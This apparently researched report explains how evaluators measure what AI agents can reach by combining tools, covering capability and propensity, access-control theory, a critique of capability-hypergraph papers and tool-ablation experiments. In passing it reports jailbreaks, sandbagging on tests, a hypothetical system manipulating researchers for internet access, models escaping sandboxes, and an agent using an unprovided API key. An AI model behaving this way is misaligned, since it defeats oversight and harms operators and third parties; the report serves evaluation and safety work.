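# Measuring what an AI agent can do when its tools are combined

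## What is being measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or somebody stops it. It acts through tools, which are anything it can call to do something or get information, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. People usually describe an agent by listing the tools they gave it, but the list is a poor guide to what the agent can do. One tool can give the agent access to another, and the machine it runs on may hold programs, passwords and connections that aren't on the list. Evaluators therefore try to measure directly what the agent can do with everything it can access, mostly because some of what it can do could be dangerous.

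The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes some of the difficulty of reproducing research on agents to this. It collects tests for five traits, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, that a system can have to varying degrees. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add the condition that an agent pursues its goals with little or no human oversight. The loop is a plainer criterion that anyone can check for.

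### From the list of tools to the reach of the agent

A language model on its own only produces text. If the text contains a command, another program has to run it and paste the output back into the model's input. This program is the harness, often called a scaffold, and it also manages the agent's memory. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers cannot safely infer how an agent will behave from how the bare model answers questions, because a harness greatly changes the model's situation, including the scale and complexity of what the model reads. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for this is preliminary.

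Evaluators usually test an agent inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. For instance, they cut off internet access or restrict which files the agent can open.

Suppose an office assistant can read files in a shared folder, run code and send email. From that list of tools, one would expect it to summarise reports, calculate totals and write to customers. But if the machine has an internet connection, the assistant can also use code to fetch web pages, which gives it a basic browser. If a file in the folder contains a key, the long password that programs use to identify themselves to a paid web service, the assistant can read the key and use it in code to access the service, which might transcribe speech or move money. It can also email people, who can grant access that no program would. None of these abilities is on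 the list, and all of them depend on the assistant's environment. Without the internet connection, for example, it could neither fetch web pages nor use the paid service.

Something close to this happened to Peter Steinberger, the programmer behind the open-source assistant OpenClaw, as he recounts in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. An early version connected WhatsApp to a coding agent on his computer. It handled text and images, but he had built nothing for sound. He absent-mindedly sent it a voice message asking about a restaurant, and it answered. According to the agent, the message had arrived as a file with no extension, so it inspected the start of the file, recognised an audio format, and converted the recording with ffmpeg, a common media program. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, was not installed, so the agent instead found a key for OpenAI's services and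 sent the recording there with curl, a program for making web requests.

This is one anecdote, and the steps come from an agent's description of its own work, which Steinberger retold on a podcast. Still, none of the steps is technically hard. A command line was enough because it gave the agent access to a converter, a key and another company's speech service.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

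The converter and the key in that story are affordances, meaning resources or opportunities for action in an agent's surroundings, whether or not anyone meant to provide them. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates it with a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. In this original sense, an affordance depends on who is using it. For AI systems, it is often more convenient to treat affordances as part of the environment and abilities as part of the system, so that an evaluator can change one while holding the other fixed.

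*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) uses this separation to distinguish three meanings of "can". The paper came from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Absolute capability is the widest category. It covers whatever a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, including ones it cannot get. Their example is a trained model in cold storage, not loaded on any computer. The model keeps its absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it cannot chat now, and it cannot bring about a situation in which it chats because somebody else would have to load it.

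Contextual capability is what the system can do right now with the affordances it has. A model without internet access is not contextually capable of browsing the web, however well it would browse if someone connected it. Reachable capability includes all of this and adds what the system could do with every further affordance it could obtain from where it stands. Here Sharkey and colleagues take GPT-4, a leading model of the time, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers. With a browser it could open a calculator page and get the sum. Six-digit addition was then outside its contextual capability and inside its reachable capability. (Newer models do such sums unaided, but the structure of the example still holds.)

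A model's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. Giving the model more affordances expands the first two sets but not the third. Training on a fixed body of text can expand its absolute capabilities, but its contextual and reachable capabilities stay small during that training because it can only make predictions about the text.

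The rest of this report is about reachable capability, which is hard to pin down. In the calculator example, an agent that already has a browser can open a calculator page in a single action, so one could fairly say that it can do the sum right now. Where contextual capability ends therefore depends on how many steps "right now" allows. The definition of reachable capability also has no time limit. An affordance counts if the system could eventually get it, and an agent with a year and a bank account could eventually get a great deal. Any actual test stops after some number of hours or some amount of text, so it measures only what the agent can reach within that limit. The same agent will also have different reachable capabilities in two different offices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system tested under restricted access may present different risks once somebody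 connects it to more powerful tools.

A system's surroundings also include people. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can interact with the world only by talking to researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capability is small, but if it is able enough, it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access. In that case, its reachable capability was large from the start. Apollo proposes auditing any change in a system's affordances.

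Researchers disagree somewhat about what a capability belongs to. Sharkey and colleagues attribute it to a system, which includes the prompts and any database the model looks things up in, because these can supply skills. For example, a model with no hacking skill may gain some from a hacking manual in its prompt. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, attribute capabilities to the model alone (its architecture and learned parameters) and treat the harness as a condition of the experiment. They regard the choice as largely a convention, and allow that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests may as well count as part of the model. For agents, it seems most useful to treat the model, harness and tools as one system, since they act together. However, this means a result for one harness does not automatically carry over to another.

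### Capability and propensity

An agent may be able to do something and hardly ever do it. Propensity is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do. The office assistant could email a private file to a stranger, but whether it would is a question of propensity. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which usually refused politely when users asked for harmful content. Users who "jailbroke" it, with prompts that got round its safeguards, obtained the content anyway. The refusals were evidence about the model's propensity and did not show that it lacked the ability.

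Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, make the distinction more exact by treating both properties as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile although it is not breaking, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. For an AI system they write the probability of a behaviour *v* as

p(*v* | π, θ)

where π stands for features of the situation and θ for hidden properties of the system. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and maps how the probability changes. Some features make the task harder or easier, such as the number of digits in a sum or the complexity of a chain of software exploits. A disposition that varies with those is a capability. Other features change the incentives, such as a request that makes a harmful act sound justified, or a hint that someone is monitoring. A disposition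 that varies with those is a propensity. Voudouris and colleagues hold that the two are conceptually independent, and they allow that π may have further dimensions, of which the availability of tools is one. That is the dimension that matters for reachable capability, with the complication that an agent can alter it while the test is running.

Harding and Sharadin offer a simpler definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this skill when he is distracted or the room is dark, so mistakes made under those conditions would not prove that he lacks it.

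Evaluators can only observe behaviour. An agent that fails at a hacking task may lack the skill, may have declined to use it, or may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test. Claims about capability and propensity also need different evidence. According to Sharkey and colleagues, one setting in which a system does a dangerous thing is enough to show that it can, whereas a claim about its propensity needs a representative sample of the many possible settings. Official rules have started to separate the terms. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's code of practice tells AI providers to examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities.

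### How estimates come out too low

An estimate of what an agent can do may be too high or too low. If a model saw the test questions during training, its score will be too high. Errors that come from tools mostly make the estimate too low, and there are three to examine: unknown combinations, undiscovered affordances and weak elicitation.

Unknown combinations arise when evaluators know every tool but have not worked out what the tools do together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists this among the ways evaluation fails, since testers assess components separately although the behaviour that matters comes from their combination. Public documents suggest that many developers do not test even the finished agent as a whole, though they may test more than they publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that only four had a system card (a document describing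 a system and its safety testing) specific to the agent, and that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25.

When an agent has undiscovered affordances, the inventory is incomplete. Steinberger could have tried every pairing of the features he had built without ever thinking of the key. Sandboxes can also have affordances that nobody has listed. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

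Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It is weak when, for example, the prompt is poor, the harness loses information the agent needed, or the evaluator allows too little text per attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that differences in elicitation changed performance on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The paper concludes that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about one testing configuration.

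These errors probably compound. An agent with more time and a better harness will search its surroundings more thoroughly, and each affordance it finds makes new combinations possible.

### Why a low estimate is worse when the capability is dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these evaluations check for capabilities specified in advance and inform decisions about the model.

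A company that underestimates its agent's skill at bookkeeping loses some sales, but underestimating its skill at breaking into computers can harm other people, because the company may release the agent with safeguards suited to a weaker one. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, the company cannot take the release back. An overestimate causes delay and needless restriction, but a developer can usually correct those later. Some companies already act on this difference. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

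An agent's success on a test shows that the behaviour is possible, but a failure shows only that the agent failed under those conditions. Sharkey and colleagues warned in 2023 that behavioural tests alone cannot conclusively show that a capability is absent. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives a similar result in a formal model. In that model, a system that has an ability can behave just like one that lacks it, so tests give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound unless the system cooperates.

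Evaluators must also decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that outputs text at random. It could by chance answer any given question correctly, but nobody would say that it knows the answer. Evaluators therefore normally ask for reliable success, although a single success may be cause for concern if the act is harmful enough. Voudouris and colleagues are stricter, arguing that neither an average score nor a worst case measures a disposition, because neither shows how success declines as the task gets harder. They are right that such scores give little basis for prediction. But a developer deciding on a release often needs to know simply whether the agent can do the task at all, and one well-documented success is enough to show that it can.

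An agent's failure at a task shows much less about what it can do than a success does, and how developers report failures matters. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish capability results explicitly as lower bounds and describe how they elicited the capabilities, so that anyone building on the model can see what the developer did and did not test.

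## Working out what a set of tools makes possible

Tests give only a lower bound on what an agent can do. Someone who can write down how the tools combine can instead calculate what the agent could do, and a calculation that leaves nothing out gives an upper bound. Computer security researchers have done such calculations since the 1970s, mostly to find out whether a user or program could ever gain access to something it shouldn't have. They found that the answer can be quick or impossible to compute, depending on the system's rules.

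### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) distinguishes permission from authority, which people often confuse when they talk about access. A program has permission to use an object, such as a file, if it can use the object directly. Its authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs it is allowed to contact. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not, but Bob can send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file even though nobody gave him permission.

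An agent's list of tools shows what it is permitted to do. Suppose an office assistant can send email but can't open the payroll system, and a clerk enters any figures that arrive by email in the right format. The assistant can then change payroll through the clerk, although its list of tools doesn't show this.

Bob's authority depends partly on who can contact whom and partly on how Alice behaves. Miller regards an exact calculation as intractable because programs can behave in so many ways, so in practice one has to choose an overestimate. The crudest method looks only at the connections and assumes that every program will pass on anything it can. This never misses a danger, but it also flags many harmless arrangements as dangerous. For instance, Alice might give Bob a go-between program that forwards his messages to a third party, Carol, until Alice switches it off. An analysis of connections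 alone must assume that the go-between might give Bob direct access to Carol, even though its programmer built it not to. Accounting for how some trusted programs behave gives a tighter estimate that is still safe. Miller's definitions were informal, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

### Why no method works for every system

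Permissions also change over time, since people share files and programs create new ones. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether one could predict where such changes lead. They described a computer's security by a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that a description of a security mechanism is incomplete without the rules, such as these commands, by which access can change.

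In this model, a right leaks if a command puts it into a cell that did not already contain it. Ordinary sharing also counts as a leak, so an analyst first removes the trusted subjects from the table and then checks whether the remaining subjects could spread the right further.

Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. They showed how to build a protection system that imitates any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject at the machine's current position also holds a right that represents the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and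 state with the new ones. When the machine runs off the end of the chain, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it reaches its final state, so no algorithm can decide for every protection system whether a right leaks.

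According to Miller, the 1976 paper shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make the question undecidable, but people often misread it as showing that the question can never be decided. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides it for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they thought such systems too restricted to be interesting. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original proof of how hard this special case is, but the undecidability proof does not depend on it.) The general question is also decidable if no command can create anything, although answering it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

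An AI agent's ability to create things makes it hard to calculate what the agent can do. An agent with a command line can write programs, open accounts and start other agents, so the number of things in its environment keeps growing while it works.

### A system where the answer comes quickly

Creation does not always make the problem hard, however. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year whose security could be decided in time proportional to its size. This was the take-grant model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a response to the undecidability result. Instead of allowing any set of commands, it fixes four:

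- Take: if Ann has the "take" right over something, she can copy any right that it holds.
- Grant: if Ann has the "grant" right over something, she can give it any right that she holds.
- Create: Ann can create a new subject or object and hold whatever rights over it she likes.
- Remove: Ann can give up rights that she holds.

Suppose an agent has the take right over a password store, and the store holds the right to edit the company's website. The agent can take the editing right in one step. Rights can also move in the opposite direction if two subjects cooperate. Say Ann can take rights from Ben, and Ben wants a right that Ann holds. Ben creates a new object and has both take and grant rights over it. Ann takes the grant right over the object from Ben and uses it to give the object the right Ben wants. Ben then takes that right from the object.

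So the direction of a take or grant link between two subjects does not matter. If a system contains only subjects, one of them can obtain a right exactly when another already holds it and a path of take and grant links connects the two. Passive objects complicate the condition because they cannot act, but an algorithm still only has to follow connections, and its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Bishop (1988) points out in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that this remains true even if the subjects can create any number of new objects. New objects do little harm because the four rules let a subject copy a right over something that already exists, but not create one.

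This analysis assumes that everybody cooperates, which is too pessimistic for an agent among ordinary people. Snyder therefore also worked out how many subjects have to conspire to share a right, and when a subject can steal one, which means obtaining it although no original owner grants it to anyone. An owner may still contribute to a theft in other ways, for example if somebody tricks them into granting access to something else. Bishop adds rules for information, which can spread where rights do not. If a colleague shows someone a document, that person learns its contents without ever having the right to open the file.

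### Hypergraphs and closure

The security models track who holds which rights. For an agent with a set of tools, a more natural question is which abilities lead to which others. A new ability often requires several existing ones at once. For example, the office assistant could use a paid web service only because it had both a key and a way to send web requests.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents such dependencies with a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, an arrow leads from one point to one other point, but a hypergraph's arrows, called hyperedges, can lead from one set of points to another set. Each point, or node, is a capability, a term Spera uses loosely for tools, services and abilities. Each hyperedge is a rule that certain capabilities together make others available, and it applies only when all of its inputs are present.

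If *A* is the set of capabilities the agent starts with, the closure cl(*A*) is the smallest set that contains *A* and the outputs of every rule whose inputs it contains. To find it, one starts with *A* and applies the rules until nothing new appears. Spera proves that a plan for reaching a goal exists if and only if the goal is in the closure, and acknowledges that the underlying theorem dates from 1976 and concerns logical rules of the same form. If the rules are complete and correct, the closure is the agent's reachable capability in the sense of Sharkey and colleagues.

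A simple procedure, called a worklist algorithm, computes the closure:

1. Give each rule a counter that starts at its number of inputs.
2. Put the starting capabilities on a list.
3. Take a capability off the list, and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires. Put any outputs that are new on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

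Suppose there are *n* capabilities and *m* rules, and no rule has more than *k* inputs. Each capability goes on the list at most once, and each counter falls at most *k* times. The running time is therefore O(*n* + *mk*), meaning it grows at most in proportion to *n* + *mk*.

One example involves five ordinary tools: a file reader, a code runner, an internet connection, an email account and a payment card. The assistant has all of them except the card. There are also six written rules.

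| Rule | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | file reader | service key |
| 2 | code runner, internet connection | web requests |
| 3 | service key, web requests | speech transcription |
| 4 | speech transcription, email | answers to voice messages |
| 5 | web requests, email | website account |
| 6 | website account, payment card | purchases |

Rule 1 holds because a file in the shared folder happens to contain a key for a transcription service. Rule 5 holds because many websites register anyone who can reply to a confirmation email. The algorithm then runs as follows.

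| Taken off the list | Counters that change | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|
| file reader | rule 1: 1 to 0 | service key |
| code runner | rule 2: 2 to 1 | |
| internet connection | rule 2: 1 to 0 | web requests |
| email | rule 4: 2 to 1; rule 5: 2 to 1 | |
| service key | rule 3: 2 to 1 | |
| web requests | rule 3: 1 to 0; rule 5: 1 to 0 | speech transcription, website account |
| speech transcription | rule 4: 1 to 0 | answers to voice messages |
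| website account | rule 6: 2 to 1 | |
| answers to voice messages | none | |

The assistant started with four capabilities and can reach nine. It still can't make purchases because Rule 6 requires the payment card, the only tool it lacks for them. The calculation took ten subtractions.

The calculation takes little computation because extra capabilities never stop a rule from firing. If thirty tools together cannot reach something, no smaller selection of them can, so nobody has to check the more than one billion possible combinations one by one.

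This depends on Spera's explicit assumption that a capability, once reached, stays available. In reality, money runs out, keys expire and websites lock accounts. An agent might have enough credit for either of two steps but not both, yet the closure would include the result of doing both. For dangerous capabilities, overestimating what an agent can do is at least safer than underestimating it.

The same rules can be written as a program in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Rule 3, for example, becomes

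has(service key) ∧ has(web requests) ⇒ has(speech transcription)

where ∧ means "and". In a second paper, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that capability hypergraphs correspond exactly to propositional Datalog, the fragment of the language without variables. The closure is the set of facts that the program derives. One practical benefit is that database researchers already have methods for updating such results when a single rule changes, without starting again. The equivalence also makes a weakness easy to see. Adding a fact to such a program never removes a conclusion, so there is no direct way to write a rule like "the agent can make payments unless a monitor is running".

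### Two safe sets that are unsafe together

A set of capabilities is called safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's main theorem, whose proof requires only three nodes, is that two safe sets can be unsafe together. Approving tools or agents one at a time therefore does not guarantee that the combination is safe.

Let *u*₁ be the ability to read confidential files, *u*₂ the ability to send messages outside the company, and *f* the forbidden result, a leak of confidential files. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then:

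- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe, because the rule still lacks *u*₂.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe, because the rule still lacks *u*₁.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

If every rule had a single input, combining two safe sets of capabilities could not produce an unsafe one. Any forbidden capability would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules, and the set containing that starting capability would already have been unsafe.

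Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine several harmless-looking privileges. Still, the proof shows that checking tools separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the set is safe. When the rules are known, checking the combined set takes fairly little extra computation, because it requires only one more closure.

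The closure also helps in deciding which tools to withhold. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so only the minimal unsafe sets matter, meaning those that become safe if any one tool is removed. Suppose the office in the earlier example wants to keep the assistant from using the paid transcription service. Among the assistant's four tools, the only minimal unsafe set is the file reader, the code runner and the internet connection. The office can block the service by withholding any one of these three, but not by withholding email alone.

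Spera claims in Theorem 9.4 that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean it has no known fast algorithm. This is wrong unless P = NP, because there is a fast algorithm. It closes the set and checks that it reaches something forbidden, then leaves out each member in turn, closes what remains, and checks that it reaches nothing forbidden. A set of ten tools needs eleven closures. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long, but only because there may be exponentially many.

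### Two further claims that fail

The same three nodes are a counterexample to a more important claim. The gain from a new capability is the number of nodes it adds to the closure, counting itself. Theorem 8.4 states that a capability never adds more to a larger set than it would to a smaller one (the technical term for these diminishing gains is submodularity). But if the agent starts with nothing, *u*₂ adds only itself, for a gain of 1. If the agent already has *u*₁, *u*₂ also adds *f*, for a gain of 2. Spera's proof applies a result about rank functions to the size of the closure, which does not in general have the property the result describes.

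Spera uses the theorem to derive a guarantee for an auditor looking for the most powerful additions to a toolset. If gains did diminish, a greedy auditor, who picks the addition with the largest gain each time, would always get at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The three nodes alone do not break this bound. With two picks the best total is 3, and a greedy auditor gets at least 2, or about 67% of it, even after an unlucky choice between ties.

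Greedy selection does fail on a slightly larger network. Suppose two capabilities unlock ten others together but nothing separately, and two decoys each unlock one capability on their own. Each decoy has a gain of 2 and everything else has a gain of 1, so a greedy auditor with two picks chooses the decoys and reaches four capabilities, a third of the twelve that the right pair would have reached. If the pair unlocked a thousand capabilities instead of ten, the share would be below one percent. An auditor who ranks tools by what each adds alone will tend to miss the combinations that are hardest to foresee.

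Theorem 10.2 has a related problem. It describes a map, the "safe audit surface", that is supposed to account for everything an agent could safely acquire from its present position. The map has three parts:

- capabilities that the agent already reaches through joint rules
- the near-miss frontier, meaning capabilities that are the only missing input of some rule and are safe to add
- a list of a chosen length that ranks possible additions by their gain

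Spera claims that this map is complete, meaning every capability the agent could safely acquire is either on it or follows from something on it.

The proof rests on a false lemma, that every safe single addition lies on the frontier. The same three nodes give a counterexample if the agent starts with nothing and *f* is now harmless. The only rule lacks two inputs, so neither is its only missing input, and the frontier is empty. Yet the agent can safely add *u*₁, then *u*₂, and so reach *f*.

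The theorem could still hold in this example, because a ranked list with three places would contain all three nodes. It fails for the network with the decoys. If the ranked list has two places, the decoys fill both, and they are also the only capabilities on the frontier. The ten capabilities that the pair unlocks are not on the map and cannot be derived from anything on it.

The definition of closure, the algorithm and the three-node proof are unaffected because they do not use the faulty theorems. An auditor can also cover some of the gap by brute force, computing the closure again with each possible pair of tools added. A hundred candidate tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which is manageable for a calculation this fast, but checking them all would still miss a combination that needs four missing tools.

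### How common joint dependencies are

The three-node problem matters in practice only if tools often depend on each other jointly. If they rarely do, an ordinary graph is enough. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public collections and reports that 42.6% contain at least one joint dependency (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3, which contains records of agents using several tools, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which breaks tasks down into graphs of tool calls.

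TaskBench includes human-verified labels of which tool calls depend on which, while a program inferred the dependencies for ToolBench. The program counted a dependency when a record contained all the inputs of a candidate rule and single-input rules could not produce the output. Two people then labelled a tenth of the records by hand, and on the ToolBench sample their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. This is good agreement between the two people, but it doesn't show that the program was right. Spera concedes that the program may systematically count too many or too few dependencies, and that one team processed both collections in the same way. Replications on two other collections were still pending when the paper appeared.

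The two papers also give different sources for the 42.6% figure. *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes it to 900 sessions from a telecoms deployment with twelve capabilities, not to records from public collections. The two descriptions cannot both be accurate. Spera also has a commercial interest in the method, since Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and Spera's paper reports a provisional patent on it.

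So the exact figure deserves little weight. The general finding is easier to believe, because joint dependencies are common in useful work. In Spera's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels all at once. The figure therefore concerns how tasks fit together, not how often a combination is dangerous or surprises its testers.

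### Rules that nobody wrote down

All of these methods start from a list of rules that somebody has to supply, and the result is only as complete as that list. Suppose nobody in the worked example had noticed the key in the shared folder, so rule 1 was missing. The algorithm would still find web requests and the website account. But it would miss the key, the transcription service and the answers to voice messages, which are three of the five capabilities the assistant gained, and the output would give no sign that anything was missing.

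Collecting rules from records of past tool use helps only with combinations that some agent has already tried, and Spera leaves open how many records it would take to learn the rules reliably. The right list of rules also depends on the agent. A rule such as "a command line and an unpatched server give control of the server" holds only for an agent that can write the attack, so a list that was complete for last year's model may lack rules that hold for this year's.

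Very generous rules don't help in choosing between toolsets. If a rule says that a command line with internet access makes everything else available, the closure will miss no danger, but it will contain almost everything for almost every agent. Miller's crudest overestimate has the same fault. A useful list has to be specific, which means it can omit things, and finding them takes experiments in which an agent searches its surroundings for itself.

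## Adding and removing tools to measure their joint effect

The most direct experiment is to run the same model on the same tasks several times, with a different set of tools each time, and compare the scores. Nobody has to write down how the tools combine, because the agent works that out itself. The experiment can therefore reveal a combination that nobody had listed, but only if some task calls for it and the agent manages to use it.

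Everything except the tools has to stay the same between runs. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* that evaluators often confuse the effect of a tool with the effect of a reworded prompt. In their experiment, they kept the instructions identical and changed only the list of available tools. Each run should also start from a fresh copy of the environment, since a file left over from one run could help the agent in the next.

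### What each kind of tool adds

Browsing gives the model facts it doesn't know. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares runs with and without tools on questions that need several facts in sequence. Without tools, the model guessed the intermediate facts from memory and carried its errors forward. With web search, it could look up each fact before moving to the next. Code execution lets the model calculate exactly and read files. In another of the paper's examples, the agent read an attached file and ran an algorithm on the data, while the model without tools could not open the file.

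Web services let an agent use software that others have built and data that others have stored. One task used by the evaluation organisation METR requires the agent to use ElevenLabs, a speech-generation company, to produce a clip in a particular person's voice. Many services also let the agent change data, such as a customer's record or a calendar.

Code execution differs in kind from the other two because the agent can use it to write tools that nobody gave it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an OpenAI model had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games and could run code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it used this one tool to write at least four others, including programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize therefore treats the scores from this setup as the combined performance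 of the model and its tools.

Code can also help by making existing tools easier to combine, even when it adds no new ability. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave agents the same tools either as separate calls or as functions they could use in code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher with code and GPT-5.4 only 1.2 points higher, while Kimi 2.6 did better with separate calls.

A condition without code can be harder to set up than it looks, because other tools may also let a model run programs. Anthropic found this when it tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model that could fetch any web address could send its own JavaScript through public websites, which ran it outside the sandbox. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.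 An evaluator who had labelled the earlier setup "browsing only" would have been measuring browsing and some code execution together.

Agents can also save and reuse the tools they write. *ToolSmith* (2026) compared agents that had eight basic tools with agents that also had tools a model had written in advance, and found that which model wrote the tools mattered most. A weak agent may therefore become more capable by using a stronger model's tools, which a test that starts without saved tools would miss. However, *The Tool Illusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether such tools help agents that use websites, and its own larger experiments found that more comprehensive tools are not necessarily better.

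Saved tools can carry faults into new settings too. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a hidden security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool from the first task was itself vulnerable, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The test had only 25 cases, all targeting known types of vulnerability, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents would act unsafely in ordinary work.

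### The interaction of two tools

Let S(A) be the score with tool A alone, S(B) the score with tool B alone, S(AB) the score with both and S(none) the score with neither. The interaction of the two tools is

S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none)

Suppose an agent completes 10% of a set of tasks without tools, 25% with code execution, 20% with a browser and 60% with both. Code execution alone adds 15 points and the browser alone adds 10, so the agent would complete 35% with both tools if the gains added up. It completes 60%, so the interaction is 25 points (60 − 25 − 20 + 10). A positive interaction means that each tool makes the other more useful, and a negative one usually means that the tools do some of the same work.

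The estimate is noisy because it combines the errors of four scores. If each condition used a different set of 100 tasks, with one attempt per task, the 95% interval around the 25-point estimate would run from about 9 to 41 points. Using the same tasks in every condition usually narrows the interval, since a hard task tends to lower all four scores.

An average can also hide interactions completely. If half the tasks require both tools and the other half can be done with either one, the agent scores 0% with no tools, 50% with each tool alone and 100% with both. The interaction is then zero, even though half the tasks are impossible without the combination. Evaluators can detect this by counting the tasks that the agent completes only with both tools, and repeating those tasks to check that the earlier failures were not bad luck.

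In a real example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to translate the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They tested the agent with every combination of three tools, including none: a compiler that reports errors in the Lean code, a search tool for looking up names and definitions, and a smaller model trained for this kind of translation. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. The table shows the percentage of successes in each of the eight conditions.

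| Other tools | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| translator | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| translator and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Without the translator, the interaction of compiler and search is 62.00 − 61.25 − 33.00 + 19.75 = −12.5 points. With the translator it is −9.75, and Zhang and colleagues report the average, −11.1. The interaction is probably negative because most of the lookups use the same Lean installation as the compiler, so error messages contain much of what a search would return. When the agent had the compiler but not the translator, adding search still reduced the number of compiler calls by about 30%, which could raise the score of an agent on a tighter budget.

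Zhang and colleagues took the score without tools from a single answer by the model, not from an agent that could revise its work in a loop. This is a weakness because any error in the baseline changes the interaction by the same amount. If such an agent would have reached 25% without tools, the interaction would be −7.25 points instead of −12.5.

### Too many combinations to test

Three tools make eight combinations, including the one with no tools, and each further tool doubles the number. Ten tools make 1,024, so running 100 tasks with five attempts each on every combination would take 512,000 runs. Evaluators therefore need shortcuts, all of which leave out some information.

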